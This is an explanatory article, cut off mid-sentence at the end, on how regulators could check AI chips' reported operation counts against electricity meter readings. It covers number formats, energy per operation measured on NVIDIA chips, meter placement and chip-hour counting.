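# Checking AI chips' operation counts against electricity use and other physical signals

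## What an on-chip operation count claims and what electricity can test

An on-chip operation count is a running total of the arithmetic an AI chip has performed, kept by the chip's own hardware or firmware. AI chips are the specialised processors that companies use to train and run large AI models. With a reliable count, a regulator or treaty body could cap or monitor the largest training runs without inspecting the models. The operator, who runs the chips, may have reasons to understate their use, so a verifier, who might be a regulator, an inspector or a rival state, checks the operator's figures. Because computation uses electricity, the verifier can compare the count with readings from a meter that the operator does not control. Research on how well this comparison works dates mostly from 2026 and uses measurements of single chips or simulated facilities.

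### Operations, FLOPs and number formats

An operation is one multiplication or addition. Training a neural network consists largely of multiplying big tables of numbers, which a chip does through long chains of multiply-and-add steps, each counted as two operations. A FLOP is a floating-point operation, meaning arithmetic on numbers stored in a binary version of scientific notation, as significant digits plus an exponent. FLOP/s means floating-point operations per second.

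The number format is the width and type of the numbers a chip computes with. The fp32 format takes 32 bits per number and fp16 takes 16, while int8 holds small whole numbers in 8 bits. Arithmetic in int8 is not floating-point, so a strict count of FLOPs would leave it out. Narrower formats are less precise, but a chip works faster in them and uses less energy per operation. NVIDIA's A100, a data-centre chip released in 2020, has a published peak of 19.5 trillion operations per second in fp32 on its general-purpose cores. On its tensor cores, which are circuits built for multiplying tables of numbers, the peak is 312 trillion in fp16 and 624 trillion in int8. A quadrillion operations could therefore take 51 seconds of the chip's time or less than two, so a count that omits the format is a poor measure of how heavily the chip was used.

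Rules usually limit the operations needed to train a particular model, whereas a hardware counter records every operation the chip executes. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, distinguish the two and count executed operations, because those use energy. If a run crashes and repeats an hour of training, the chips execute that hour twice although the model needed it once. Chips also run tests, abandoned experiments and services for users. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, therefore treat measured use as an upper bound on what any single workload consumed. A verifier who sees a low count on every relevant chip can rule out a large training run, but can't tell from a high count what the chips were doing.

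### Thresholds and licences

The best-known use of operation counts is in reporting thresholds. A US executive order of October 2023 required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, until the new administration revoked it in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations poses systemic risk, and requires its developer to assess and mitigate those risks and report serious incidents. Heim and colleagues estimate that 10^26 operations would occupy about 60,000 of NVIDIA's H100 chips for 90 days, if the chips achieved 34 per cent of their peak rate. That is roughly 1.7 × 10^21 operations per chip, far below the threshold, so a verifier has to add up counts from tens of thousands of chips and establish which of them worked together.

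These rules currently depend on what developers choose to report. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed the arrangements in the EU, the US and the UK and found no independent technical way to check a reported training total in any of them.

A chip could also enforce a licence based on its own count. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) describes a licence in the form of a small, cryptographically signed file that names the chip, an allowance and a serial number. When the chip starts up or exhausts its allowance, it checks its memory for a valid licence that it has not used before. If it finds one, it raises its allowance by the stated amount; otherwise it halts. This design meters clock cycles instead of operations because it is meant only to enable or disable chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*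 (2025) gives each chip a budget in FLOPs, so that training above a certain scale requires fresh approval from a national regulator or treaty body.

Some proposals would require several governments to sign the licence. Small jobs would then run freely within the standing budget, while a very large run would need the consent of all the signatories, or a majority of them. Ansari rates this kind of multi-party approval as speculative. Nobody has built a prototype, and it is unclear, for instance, what should happen when a signatory fails to respond.

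### What today's chips report

Current AI chips already contain performance counters, which engineers use to diagnose slow programs. According to Ansari, the H100 has counters for floating-point operations, instructions, memory accesses, traffic between chips and power consumption. Operators normally see less direct figures. NVIDIA's *GPU Profiling Metrics* lists separate readings for the fp16, fp32, fp64 and tensor circuits, each giving the percentage of clock cycles in which that circuit was active. Operators can estimate the number of operations from these percentages. For example, if an A100's tensor circuits were active in fp16 for half of an hour's cycles, the estimate is half the peak rate of 312 trillion operations per second, multiplied by 3,600 seconds, or about 5.6 × 10^17 operations. NVIDIA notes that the readings are averages over an interval and do not identify the program or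 instruction behind them.

For governance, a bigger problem is that users can directly control and reset these counters. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a secure meter to replace them, which would sit outside the user's control and reset only on permitted occasions, such as the renewal of a licence. A monotonic counter, one that can rise but never fall, would preserve the total when the chip loses power. This is difficult because an operation count changes far too quickly to write into permanent memory at every step, and constant rewriting wears that memory out. One suggestion is to save the total every hour and fit a capacitor that holds just enough charge to save the latest value when the power fails.

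The remaining part is attestation, in which the chip signs each report with a secret cryptographic key and the verifier checks the signature against a matching public key in a register. A valid signature shows that the report came from that chip and that nobody altered it on the way, but the count will still be wrong if the meter recorded it incorrectly.

The H100 has some of the parts needed for a tamper-resistant operation counter, including keys that NVIDIA fuses into the chip during manufacture and a start-up routine that accepts only signed firmware. No one appears to have combined them into such a counter for governance. In April 2026, Ansari listed on-chip metering among the mechanisms that still need research and development, and cited an assessment that found no functional prototypes. Ansari also reported an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it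 would take four more years for enough chips to have the feature. Later in 2026, Kimpson and colleagues wrote that such a scheme needs tamper-resistant read-outs and attested monitoring firmware, which do not yet exist.

### How a count can be wrong

A verifier who converts activity percentages into operations can get the count wrong by accident, by assuming the wrong number format or clock speed. On an A100 at peak rates, mistaking int8 work for fp16 halves the count.

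Someone can also make a count wrong deliberately, most easily by stopping the counter. For legitimate reasons, NVIDIA supplies a command that pauses the collection of profiling data, and any work done during the pause is missing from those figures. Cutting the power can have a similar effect on a counter that loses its total without power, and a well-timed cut might corrupt a counter while it is saving its total.

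An operator could also alter the number. With today's counters, a reset may be enough. With a secure meter, the operator would have to replace the firmware, physically attack the circuit, or extract the secret key and use it to sign false reports. Equipment for physical attacks, such as focused ion beams that can modify a finished chip, is becoming cheaper.

An operator can replay a genuine signed message without forging anything, for example by submitting the report from a quiet week again after a busy one, or by using one licence twice. For licences, the proposed remedy is a serial number that rises with each issue, so that the chip can reject any number lower than the last one it accepted, and a device number that ties the licence to a single chip. Count reports would need a similar protection, such as a fresh random number from the verifier that the chip must include in what it signs.

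Finally, even a secure counter is of no use if the verifier does not know the chip exists. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, cite figures from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI attributed 1.12 million of the remaining 4.5 million to China and the rest to smaller known firms and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that between hundreds of thousands and millions of chips have no known owner. A building's electricity record would reveal some of these failures of the count and miss others.

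### The two tests an electricity reading permits

Power is the rate at which a device uses energy, measured in watts. Energy is the total used over time, measured in joules, and one joule is one watt for one second. Electricity bills use the kilowatt-hour, which is 1,000 watts for an hour, or 3.6 million joules. Ansari cites a figure of about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day for training the language model BLOOM, which is equivalent to a steady draw of 150 kilowatts. An operation count should be compared with total energy rather than with power at any one moment, because the count and the energy are both totals over the same period.

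Suppose the operator declares N operations in a stated format, and the verifier knows roughly what one such operation costs in energy. Part of the electricity also goes on overhead, the power a chip draws whether or not it computes. The energy E on the meter should then lie between a floor and a ceiling:

(lowest cost per operation × N) + lowest overhead ≤ E ≤ (highest cost per operation × N) + highest overhead

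An energy reading above the ceiling suggests hidden computation, since the declared work could not have used that much energy even on the most generous assumptions. A reading below the floor suggests that the count is invented, or that the chip used a number format that takes less energy than the one the operator declared.

Kimpson and colleagues found that fp16 operations on one A100 used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) each, depending mainly on the values being multiplied. They divided all the energy the busy chip used by the number of operations it performed, so these figures already include its overhead during the work. If a chip was busy throughout and its declared count is 10^18 of these operations, the meter should therefore show between 0.31 and 0.61 kilowatt-hours. A reading of 0.15 or 1 kilowatt-hour would need explaining. These limits are provisional because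 the team read the energy from the chip's own sensor and could not vary its clock speed. A lower clock speed and voltage could reduce the minimum.

Kimpson and colleagues use only the ceiling. They assume that the declared work really ran, so hidden work can only add energy. If a verifier drops that assumption, the same arithmetic also gives a floor. For example, an operator might move chips to a secret site and keep submitting plausible reports for them, and the original building would then use too little electricity for its declared count. But if hidden work replaces declared work that never ran, the total energy can come out right and both tests can pass. Both tests also miss any discrepancy small enough to fit between the floor and the ceiling. Kimpson and colleagues state that a power meter cannot by itself confirm that the declared work took place. That requires other evidence, such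 as running the work again on hardware the verifier trusts.

Even so, a meter on the supply cable is independent of the operator in a way that no on-chip counter can fully match. Every on-chip reading, including the chip's own measurement of its power, comes from hardware the operator possesses and usually reaches the verifier through software the operator runs. The verifier can choose, calibrate and seal the meter, and its reading passes through no hardware or software under the operator's control. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, treat such external sensors as a separate verification layer, largely independent of the security features inside the chip. They also note that engineers could fit the sensors around chips already in service, which matters while secure counters remain years away. But someone has to manufacture and install the sensors,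 the analysis probably needs a separate trusted computing cluster, and parts of the method remain unsolved. The verifier must also guard the meter, although that is a more familiar task than proving that a processor with tens of billions of transistors gives accurate readings.

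## Working out how much electricity an operation costs

To turn a meter reading into a number of operations, a verifier needs to know the least and the most energy that one operation can take. In tests on one model of chip, the most demanding operations used about 25 times as much energy as the least demanding. Most of that difference came from the operator's choices, which an electricity meter doesn't show.

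### From power to energy per operation

A digital chip holds each bit as a high or low voltage on a small section of circuit. That section behaves like a capacitor, a component that stores electric charge, so changing the bit means charging or discharging it. The energy this takes is proportional to the capacitance and to the square of the voltage. Multiplying by the number of switching events per second gives the standard power law for digital circuits, which Kimpson and colleagues take as their starting point:

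P = αCV²f + P₀

Here C is the total capacitance of the chip's circuits, α is the fraction of it that switches in each clock cycle, V is the supply voltage and f is the clock speed in cycles per second. P₀ is the overhead power, including what is lost to leakage, the current that flows through transistors even when they are not switching.

Suppose the chip completes n operations in each cycle, so that its rate of operations is F = n × f. An A100 at its top clock speed of 1.41 billion cycles per second and its fp16 peak of 312 trillion operations per second completes about 221,000 operations per cycle. Replacing f with F/n in the power law gives:

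P = α(C/n)V² × F + P₀

The coefficient of F is the energy per operation, r = α(C/n)V², in joules. Over any period, the chip's total energy is r times the number of operations, plus the overhead energy.

Clock speed does not appear in r. A chip that runs twice as fast at the same voltage uses twice as much power on arithmetic, but it also finishes twice as many operations, so each one uses the same energy. Kimpson and colleagues checked this on an A100 with matrix multiplications of ten different sizes. Among those that kept the arithmetic circuits busy, power rose with the rate of operations in an almost straight line (R² = 0.99). Other kinds of work fell on different lines, so r depends on the workload as well as the chip.

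An operator can affect each part of the formula. The fraction α depends on the values being multiplied. When numbers pass through a circuit one after another, only the bits that differ between them need to switch. Two random numbers differ in about half their bits, and two zeros differ in none. A sequence that alternates between 0101 and 1010 switches every bit at each step.

The capacitance per operation, C/n, depends on the number format and on where the data are stored. Narrower formats need smaller multiplying circuits and let the chip complete more operations per cycle. Numbers in main memory have to cross much more wiring to reach those circuits than numbers in the cache, a small memory on the chip itself. Kimpson and colleagues cite an estimate that each access to main memory uses about a hundred times as much energy as an access to on-chip memory.

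A given percentage change in the voltage V affects energy more than the same change in any other factor, because the formula squares V. Clock speed affects energy indirectly through voltage, since chips need a higher voltage to run at a higher clock speed. *GreenLLM*, a 2025 study of energy use in language-model services, assumes that the two rise roughly in proportion. *Joule is FLOP* (2026), which models the energy use of NVIDIA's B200, disputes this. It reports that voltage stays nearly flat at low clock speeds and climbs steeply near the top of the range, and that assuming proportionality leads to large errors in predicted energy.

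Slowing a chip down from its top speed therefore reduces the energy used per operation only until the voltage stops falling. Below that point, a slower clock increases the energy per operation because the overhead runs for longer. *GreenLLM* (2025) found this pattern when measuring the energy a chip used to read users' prompts. Energy fell sharply as the clock rose from 400 megahertz to about 900 or 1,000, and increased again above 1,100 to 1,200. An operator who wanted to use the least energy per operation would choose a clock speed in the middle of the range.

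### Measurements on an A100

Kimpson and colleagues measured these effects by having one A100 multiply pairs of 2,048 × 2,048 matrices. Each multiplication takes 2 × 2,048³ operations, or about 17 billion, so they knew the number of operations without needing a counter. They ran multiplications back to back for about 1.5 seconds at a time and divided the energy by the number of operations.

The 60 combinations covered five formats, two data locations and six kinds of operand, the operands being the numbers that the chip multiplies. The formats were fp32, fp16, int8 and two others. One, tf32, takes fp32 numbers but drops some of their precision so that the tensor cores can multiply them. The other, bf16, has the same width as fp16 but trades precision for a wider range of magnitudes. For the first location, the chip reused one pair of matrices that largely fitted in its 40-megabyte cache.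 For the second, it rotated through eight pairs, so that it had to fetch each from main memory again. The operands were:

- zeros;
- whole numbers from 0 to 3;
- random numbers with every other column set to zero;
- random numbers spread evenly between −1 and 1;
- random numbers from a bell curve, as a stand-in for the data in a real model;
- alternating bit patterns designed to switch as many bits as possible.

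To isolate one factor, the team held the other two fixed, divided the highest energy per operation by the lowest, and took the median of these ratios. For number format, the median ratio was 13.5. Much of this difference comes from fp32, which runs on the A100's general-purpose cores at a sixteenth of the fp16 speed while the chip still draws hundreds of watts. The combination that used the most energy, fp32 with alternating bits, took 19.5 picojoules per operation. At the peak fp32 rate, that amounts to 380 watts, close to the chip's rated 400.

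The electricity used per operation varied 1.88-fold with the operand values. Zeros used the least, and the last three kinds of operand in the list used similar amounts to each other. Honest work on ordinary data is therefore likely to be near the top of the range, since only multiplications of zeros, which compute nothing useful, are at the bottom.

Earlier tests support an effect of about this size. Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power*, ran the same 64-bit matrix multiplication on an A100 with different values and saw power vary by up to 67 per cent. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), which reviews this work, reports that the chip drew 67 per cent more power with random values than with fixed ones and ran about 4 per cent more slowly, so each operation used about 1.74 times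 as much energy. The same review describes a 2024 study that found power changes of nearly 40 per cent and repeated some experiments on three other NVIDIA GPU models, including the H100.

Where the data was stored changed the electricity used per operation by a factor of only 1.04. In a large matrix multiplication, the chip uses each number thousands of times after fetching it, so fetching adds little electricity per operation. Kimpson and colleagues expect this factor to be substantially larger for work that fetches more data per operation.

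They could not measure the effect of voltage because they could not control the clock speed, which stayed between 1,335 and 1,410 megahertz throughout. They assume a factor of about 1.5, reasoning that chips run near 1 volt and vary it by roughly 10 per cent either way, which gives (1.1/0.9)² ≈ 1.5.

Multiplying the three measured factors predicts a 26.5-fold range in energy. The measured range was 24.8-fold, from 0.786 picojoules for int8 zeros to 19.5 for fp32 with alternating bits, so the factors act almost independently. Within fp16, energy ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules, or 2.00-fold, against a predicted 1.96. When the team repeated the measurements on three more A100s, the ends of the ranges agreed to within 2 to 3 per cent. A verifier could therefore calibrate on its own A100s and apply the results to an operator's A100s, but nobody has shown that this works between different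 models of chip.

All these figures include a share of the overhead, so Kimpson and colleagues ran a second experiment to measure the energy used by one extra operation. In a ten-second window, they gave the chip a fixed burst of fp16 work, added a varying number of multiplications by zeros, and left it idle for the remaining time. Each added operation used 0.53 picojoules in int8 and 0.77 in fp16. Dividing total energy by total operations gave figures that were higher by 0.26 and 0.39 picojoules, respectively.

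At the speeds the chip reached, those differences are 80 to 96 watts. This is close to the overhead the team measured directly, which ranged from 63 watts on a cold chip to 96 watts just after heavy work. The higher figures are appropriate for declared work that keeps a chip busy, while the lower ones are appropriate for work added to a chip that would have been on anyway. The lower figures matter for the limit on hidden computation.

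### Converting kilowatt-hours into operations

Dividing a kilowatt-hour by the cost of an operation gives the number of operations it could have paid for on a busy A100:

- if the verifier knows the work ran in fp16, between 1.6 × 10^18 and 3.3 × 10^18 operations;
- if the verifier doesn't know the format, between 0.18 × 10^18 and 4.6 × 10^18.

After the energy itself, the number format is the most useful fact to establish, because knowing it narrows the uncertainty from about 25-fold to twofold. On the same figures, 10^26 operations would use between 31 and 61 gigawatt-hours at the chips in fp16, and between 22 and 542 gigawatt-hours if the format were unknown. If the operator can also change the clock speed and voltage, all these ranges widen, by up to about half if the assumed voltage factor is right.

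### Differences between chips

Newer chips generally perform more operations per joule, so the verifier also has to know which models are in the building. A rough guide to a chip's operations per joule is its rated speed divided by its rated power, the maximum that the maker specifies for sustained use. The table uses the A100 speeds that Kimpson and colleagues quote from NVIDIA. The other ratings come from Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025). Their paper, *An Inquiry into Datacenter TCO for LLM Inference with FP8*, compares NVIDIA's H100, the successor to the A100, with Intel's Gaudi 2. Fp8 is an 8-bit floating-point format, and the 16-bit figure for the H100 is half its fp8 speed.

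| Chip | Format | Rated speed (trillion operations per second) | Rated power (watts) | Operations per joule (trillion) | Picojoules per operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | fp32 | 19.5 | 400 | 0.05 | 20.5 |
| A100 | tf32 | 156 | 400 | 0.39 | 2.56 |
| A100 | fp16, bf16 | 312 | 400 | 0.78 | 1.28 |
| A100 | int8 | 624 | 400 | 1.56 | 0.64 |
| H100 | fp16, bf16 | 995 | 700 | 1.42 | 0.70 |
| H100 | fp8 | 1,990 | 700 | 2.84 | 0.35 |
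| Gaudi 2 | fp8 | 865 | 600 | 1.44 | 0.69 |

If a verifier assumed A100s running fp16 but the building held H100s running fp8, the estimate of operations would be too low by a factor of 3.6.

Ratings are only a guide, because chips rarely reach their rated speed and don't always draw their rated power. When Kim and colleagues multiplied fp8 matrices of several sizes, the H100 reached at most 59 per cent of its rated speed while drawing 690 watts, which works out to 1.7 trillion operations per joule. The Gaudi 2 reached 94 per cent of its rated speed while drawing 460 watts, which works out to 1.8 trillion. The two chips were therefore about equally efficient in this test, although the H100 is twice as efficient according to their ratings. The H100 was less efficient with smaller matrices, falling from 1.7 trillion operations per joule with 4,096 rows and columns to 0.6 trillion with 1,024.

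The gain in energy efficiency from one chip generation to the next also varies with the work. Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do the Joules Go?*, measured the energy use of 46 AI models in 1,858 configurations on the H100 and its successor, the B200. In text generation at matched response times, the B200 used less energy in 88 per cent of comparisons. The median saving was 35 per cent, but individual results ranged from 82 per cent less energy to 53 per cent more, so no single multiplier would convert an H100 calibration into one for the B200.

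Newer chips also offer more formats. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) timed matrix multiplication on NVIDIA's GB200, which is from the same generation as the B200. The multiplication ran 1.78 times as fast in bf16 as in tf32, 3.27 times as fast in fp8, and 6.10 times as fast in a 4-bit format called NVFP4. A verifier that considers only formats of 8 bits or more would miss the fastest of these.

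The format in a program's code may not be the one the chip uses, either. *Exceeding the Numerical and Performance Characteristics of IEEE-754 SGEMM* (2026) tested a setting on the GB200 that builds each fp32 matrix multiplication out of bf16 ones. For matrices of 2,048 rows or more, this was about 40 per cent more energy-efficient than true fp32. Users can switch it on without changing their program, and the chip then executes several bf16 operations for every fp32 operation in the code. A count from the code would therefore differ from a count from the hardware, even if both were reported honestly.

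### Work that waits for memory

All the ranges measured on the A100 come from multiplying large matrices, where arithmetic is the bottleneck. When memory is the bottleneck instead, the chip can draw a lot of power while performing few operations. The main example is a language model generating text.

A language model answers a request in two phases. In the first, called prefill, it processes the whole prompt at once, in large matrix multiplications that keep the chip's arithmetic circuits busy. In the second, called decode, it produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the chip rereads the model's weights (the billions of numbers learned in training) from main memory. Operators reduce the reading per request by batching, or processing many requests together, so that each read of the weights serves all of them.

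Kim and colleagues calculated that a Gaudi 2 needs at least 360 operations for every byte it reads to keep its arithmetic circuits fully occupied. The main decode calculation performs only about one operation per byte for each request in the batch in bf16, or two in fp8, so a batch of 64 gives 64 or 128 operations per byte. Batching doesn't help with attention, the step that relates each new token to the earlier ones, because every request has its own stored data. On matrices shaped like those in decode, with a batch of 64, the H100 reached about 134 trillion operations per second in fp8, which was 7 per cent of its rated speed and no faster than in bf16.

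Power falls by much less than speed between prefill and decode. *The xPU-athalon* (2026) compared AI chips from several makers and found that the A100 and H100 drew roughly 50 to 60 per cent of their rated power during decode. AMD's MI300 drew about 80 per cent, and the chip from Cerebras drew as much in decode as in prefill. Part of the reason is that the A100, H100 and MI300 drew about 20 per cent of their rated power even when idle. Reading memory also takes power. *Seeing is Free, Speaking is Not* (2026) found that two small NVIDIA processors drew about the same power in both phases, and attributes this to the memory and its connections staying busy throughout.

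Figures for the H100's power draw differ, probably because they are based on different numbers of simultaneous requests. *RPU* (2026), a proposal for a chip specialised in decode, gives the H100's draw as 34 per cent of rated power in decode and 90 per cent in prefill. *The 1/W Law* (2026) models the H100's draw as rising from 43 per cent to 86 per cent as the chip handles more requests at once.

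The energy used per operation can therefore be very high. Kim and colleagues found that an H100 reached 14.4 trillion operations per second in bf16 with a batch of eight and matrices 4,096 wide. If it drew half its rated power at that speed, each operation would use about 24 picojoules, more than the A100's most energy-intensive fp32 arithmetic. *RPU* gives about 1 picojoule per bf16 operation for work that keeps the H100's arithmetic circuits busy, and 10 to 1,000 times as much for text generation in small batches.

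Chung and colleagues found that increasing the batch size could cut the energy per token by a factor of three to five. On one B200, the language model Qwen 3 32B used 0.151 joules per token for ordinary conversation in batches of 512. For long reasoning problems it used 0.312 joules per token, because each request filled more memory and the chip could handle only 128 at once. The model needs about two operations per token for each of its 32 billion parameters, so these figures work out to roughly 2.4 and 4.9 picojoules per operation. These estimates are somewhat high because they leave out the operations for attention and for reading the prompt. Even so, they are several times the H100's rated energy per operation in a 16-bit format.

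Some of the rules for large matrix multiplications do not hold here. For example, a narrower format does not reliably save energy. Chung and colleagues found that fp8 used more energy than bf16 in all seven comparisons with batches of 8 to 16, by a median of 30 per cent. In batches of 65 to 256, fp8 used less energy in 11 of 12 comparisons, but the median saving was only 11 per cent.

Clock speed also no longer cancels out, because a faster clock adds cycles in which the arithmetic circuits wait for data. *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* (2026) found that raising the clock above 1,590 megahertz increased power during decode by about 9 per cent but made it almost no faster. Fixing the clock at a lower speed saved up to 32 per cent of the energy and slowed the work by less than 1 per cent.

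Training can be inefficient too. Latif, Newkirk and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*, trained the same image classifier twice on a server with eight H100s. Both runs passed over the same images 200 times, so they needed about the same arithmetic, but the first used four times as much electricity. It processed images in batches of 512 and used 123 kilowatt-hours over almost 27 hours, with the chips on average 36 per cent busy. The second used batches of 4,096 and took 30 kilowatt-hours in just over five hours, with the chips 77 per cent busy. The server drew 1.86 kilowatts when idle, so idle power alone accounts for about 50 kilowatt-hours of the first run and 10 of the second.

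A verifier who applied the A100's fp16 range to a data center running chatbots could overestimate the number of operations more than tenfold. A dishonest operator would benefit more from an underestimate, and could cause one by claiming that electricity used for training went to text generation, which uses more electricity per operation.

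## Choosing where to measure the electricity

The energy use measured on the A100 is for a single chip, but a verifier's meter may cover a whole server, rack or building. Electricity reaches the chip through the utility's line, the building's switchboards, a panel that feeds several racks, the rack and the server's power supply. Baker and colleagues describe a trade-off between accuracy and the number of meters. A verifier who meters only the chips needs to know only their energy efficiency. A verifier who meters closer to the utility's line must also estimate and subtract the electricity used by other processors, network switches and cooling, which adds error. But a few standard electricity meters may be enough for a whole data centre, whereas precise readings for every chip could take thousands of instruments.

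### The chip's own sensor

NVIDIA's data-centre chips measure their own power with a shunt resistor, which has a very small, known resistance and sits in the path of the incoming current. The voltage across it gives the current, and current multiplied by supply voltage gives power. Software on the server reads the result through NVML, NVIDIA's management library. According to *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* (2026), which used NVML on the H100 and H200, the figure covers the whole circuit board, including the memory. The sensor is already built in, so it adds no hardware cost, but the operator controls it.

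Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-time Power Measurements*, examined this sensor on more than 70 GPUs and checked its readings against an external meter on about 20 of them. NVIDIA's documentation at the time gave the sensor's accuracy as within 5 watts. They found that errors grew with power and mostly stayed within about 5 per cent, which would be 35 watts for an H100 drawing its full 700. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) also gives the 5 per cent figure, citing NVIDIA documentation, but NVIDIA appears to state it only for much older chips.

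The errors followed no pattern by model or manufacturer, so they may partly cancel across thousands of chips. On each card, the reading rose almost perfectly linearly with the true power. A verifier could therefore measure a card's error once against a trusted meter and correct its later readings, as long as the operator did not alter them.

On the A100, the sensor also misses three-quarters of the running time, because its reading updates about every 100 milliseconds and averages only 25 milliseconds of that. The H100 has the same gap in its "instant" mode, but its default reading is an average over the past second. Yang and colleagues ran a test load on an A100 that switched between high and low power every 100 milliseconds. The energy error depended on which part of the cycle the sensor's window covered, and its standard deviation reached 30 per cent. Adding short delays, so that the window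 fell on different parts of the cycle, cut this to below 5 per cent.

NVML also provides a running total of energy in millijoules. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) used this total because one-second averages blur short bursts of work. *Minibatch persistency, eight years later* (2026) found the counter on data-centre cards, including server cards from NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, but not on workstation or consumer cards. Kimpson and colleagues took their A100 measurements from the chip's energy counter, so any error in the counter also affects their figures for picojoules per operation. If the counter read 5 per cent low, honestly reported work would appear to use about 5 per cent too much energy on an accurate external meter.

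Tests on newer chips are scarcer, and they show consistency more clearly than accuracy. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) compared the built-in sensor with an external meter on two NVIDIA cards, the L40 and the older Quadro RTX 5000. The two readings were linearly related (R² above 0.99), with a constant gap for the power used by the rest of the computer. The study also repeated each training measurement four times on six GPUs, including an A100, and average power varied by 0.2 to 1.7 per cent between repeats. But a sensor can give repeatable readings that are several per cent too high or too low. For AMD's chips, *Fine-Grained Power and Energy Attribution on AMD GPU/APU-Based Exascale Nodes* (2026) describes itself as among the first studies to examine on-chip and off-chip sensors together on the MI250X and MI300.

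### A meter on the chip's supply cable

Yang and colleagues used a small commercial meter as their reference, placed between the computer's power supply and the GPU so that the current passes through a shunt resistor outside the card. It measures voltage to within 0.1 volts and current to within 0.5 amperes, so for a chip drawing 400 watts at 12 volts, the power reading could be off by a little over 2 per cent. The team logged 5,000 readings a second, whereas NVIDIA's own sensors provide about ten a second, according to *PowerSensor3* (2025), a paper on an open-source external sensor.

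Fitting such a meter means interrupting the electricity supply. GPUs that plug into a standard expansion slot also draw up to 75 watts through the slot, so Yang and colleagues used an adapter to route that current through the meter. Even then, they could miss up to 10 watts.

A clamp around the cable is easier to fit than a shunt resistor. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, put a Rogowski coil, a flexible loop of wound wire, around the cable supplying an H200. The coil produces a voltage when the current through the cable changes, and the equipment recorded this voltage about 200,000 times a second. The recordings can help identify the kind of work a chip is doing, but they don't give its energy use, because the coil does not respond to steady current and Kimpson did not measure the supply voltage. Hall-effect clamps, which sense the cable's magnetic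 field, can measure steady current, although Yang and colleagues consider them less accurate than shunt resistors.

The verifier can own a meter or clamp of this kind, but installing one for every chip is difficult. Chips in large AI servers usually share a board and have no individual cables to clamp. Baker and colleagues expect that precise measurement could require redesigning servers to add an interposer, a small board between the chip and its power supply, for each of thousands of chips.

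### The server and the rack

A server usually has a small management controller that monitors the hardware separately from the main system and reports the server's power draw. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) read this controller once a second on a server with two Blackwell GPUs. The power left after subtracting the GPUs, main processors and memory went to fans, losses in voltage conversion, the power supply, drives and other small components. The controller belongs to the operator, so a verifier would need a meter outside the server to get an independent reading.

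The natural place to measure is the rack's power distribution unit (PDU), the bank of outlets that the servers plug into. Latif and colleagues read the PDU once a minute to measure the power drawn by their server with eight H100s. The manufacturer rates this server at 10.2 kilowatts, but it drew at most 8.48 kilowatts, about 17 per cent less, in a stress test that loaded the GPUs, processors and memory together. While it trained a 13-billion-parameter language model, with the GPUs 93 per cent busy on average, its median draw was 7.92 kilowatts.

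Epoch AI estimates the peak power demand of large clusters by multiplying the chips' rated power by 1.82, which allows for processors, network switches, storage and other equipment. The multiplier comes from NVIDIA's specifications for its DGX H100 server, which is rated at 10.2 kilowatts and contains eight 700-watt chips that together account for 5.6 kilowatts.

This is reasonable for estimating peak demand but can mislead a verifier who works backwards from a meter reading. Dividing the language-model run's 7.92 kilowatts by 1.82 gives 4.4 kilowatts for the GPUs. If they actually drew their full 5.6 kilowatts, the multiplier should have been 1.41. The verifier would then have underestimated their energy use by 22 per cent, which helps an operator who wants to hide computation.

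The right multiplier also varies with the equipment. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta site with 83,000 of NVIDIA's GB200 chips. The power plan for a 36-chip rack totals 56 kilowatts with every component at its expected peak. The chips and their memory take 34.6 kilowatts of that, giving a multiplier of 1.62. The paper also reports that GPUs typically account for more than 70 per cent of a rack's power, which would make the multiplier less than 1.43.

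Newer chips don't always draw their rated power either. *Matching Workloads to Blackwell* (Zand, Nguyen and Runesha, 2026) found that NVIDIA's B300 drew only 36 to 53 per cent of its rated 1,100 watts on some image-processing work, but 95 to 97 per cent on another image model.

Meta's racks also show why a verifier should test rack meters before trusting them. A circuit in each rack's power supply measures voltage and current and averages the power over a second, and the result can be logged every few seconds. Ardestani and colleagues compared these readings with an oscilloscope on the rack's supply and with sensors on the panel upstream. The power supplies consistently read too high, probably because of how they average and because they are designed to avoid under-reporting. For operations, Meta corrects the readings by taking the 70th percentile of each minute's samples, which closely matches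 the panel sensors. The panel sensors are more accurate, but they can't show which rack used the power because each panel supplies up to 197.5 kilowatts, enough for three or four of these racks.

### Counting chip-hours

Rack meters are better suited to measuring how long chips ran than how many operations they performed. Baker and colleagues propose counting chip-hours, the hours each chip was active, with electricity meters on the PDU connected to each server. The meter then only has to distinguish a busy server from an idle one. Latif and colleagues' server drew a median of 4.68 kilowatts in the less busy of their two image-classifier runs, against 1.86 when idle. A meter with a 10 per cent error could still tell these apart.

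The factors that change energy per operation therefore affect chip-hours much less than they affect an operation count. Operators are also familiar with chip-hours, since the industry bills by them.

If a verifier instead tries to convert power into operations, Baker and colleagues expect that the measurements might yield only a set of possible counts, such as one if the chip was training a model in a certain way and another if it was answering users. The operator would then have to produce the results of one of those workloads.

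To check the chip-hours, the verifier calculates how many of them the declared work should have taken:

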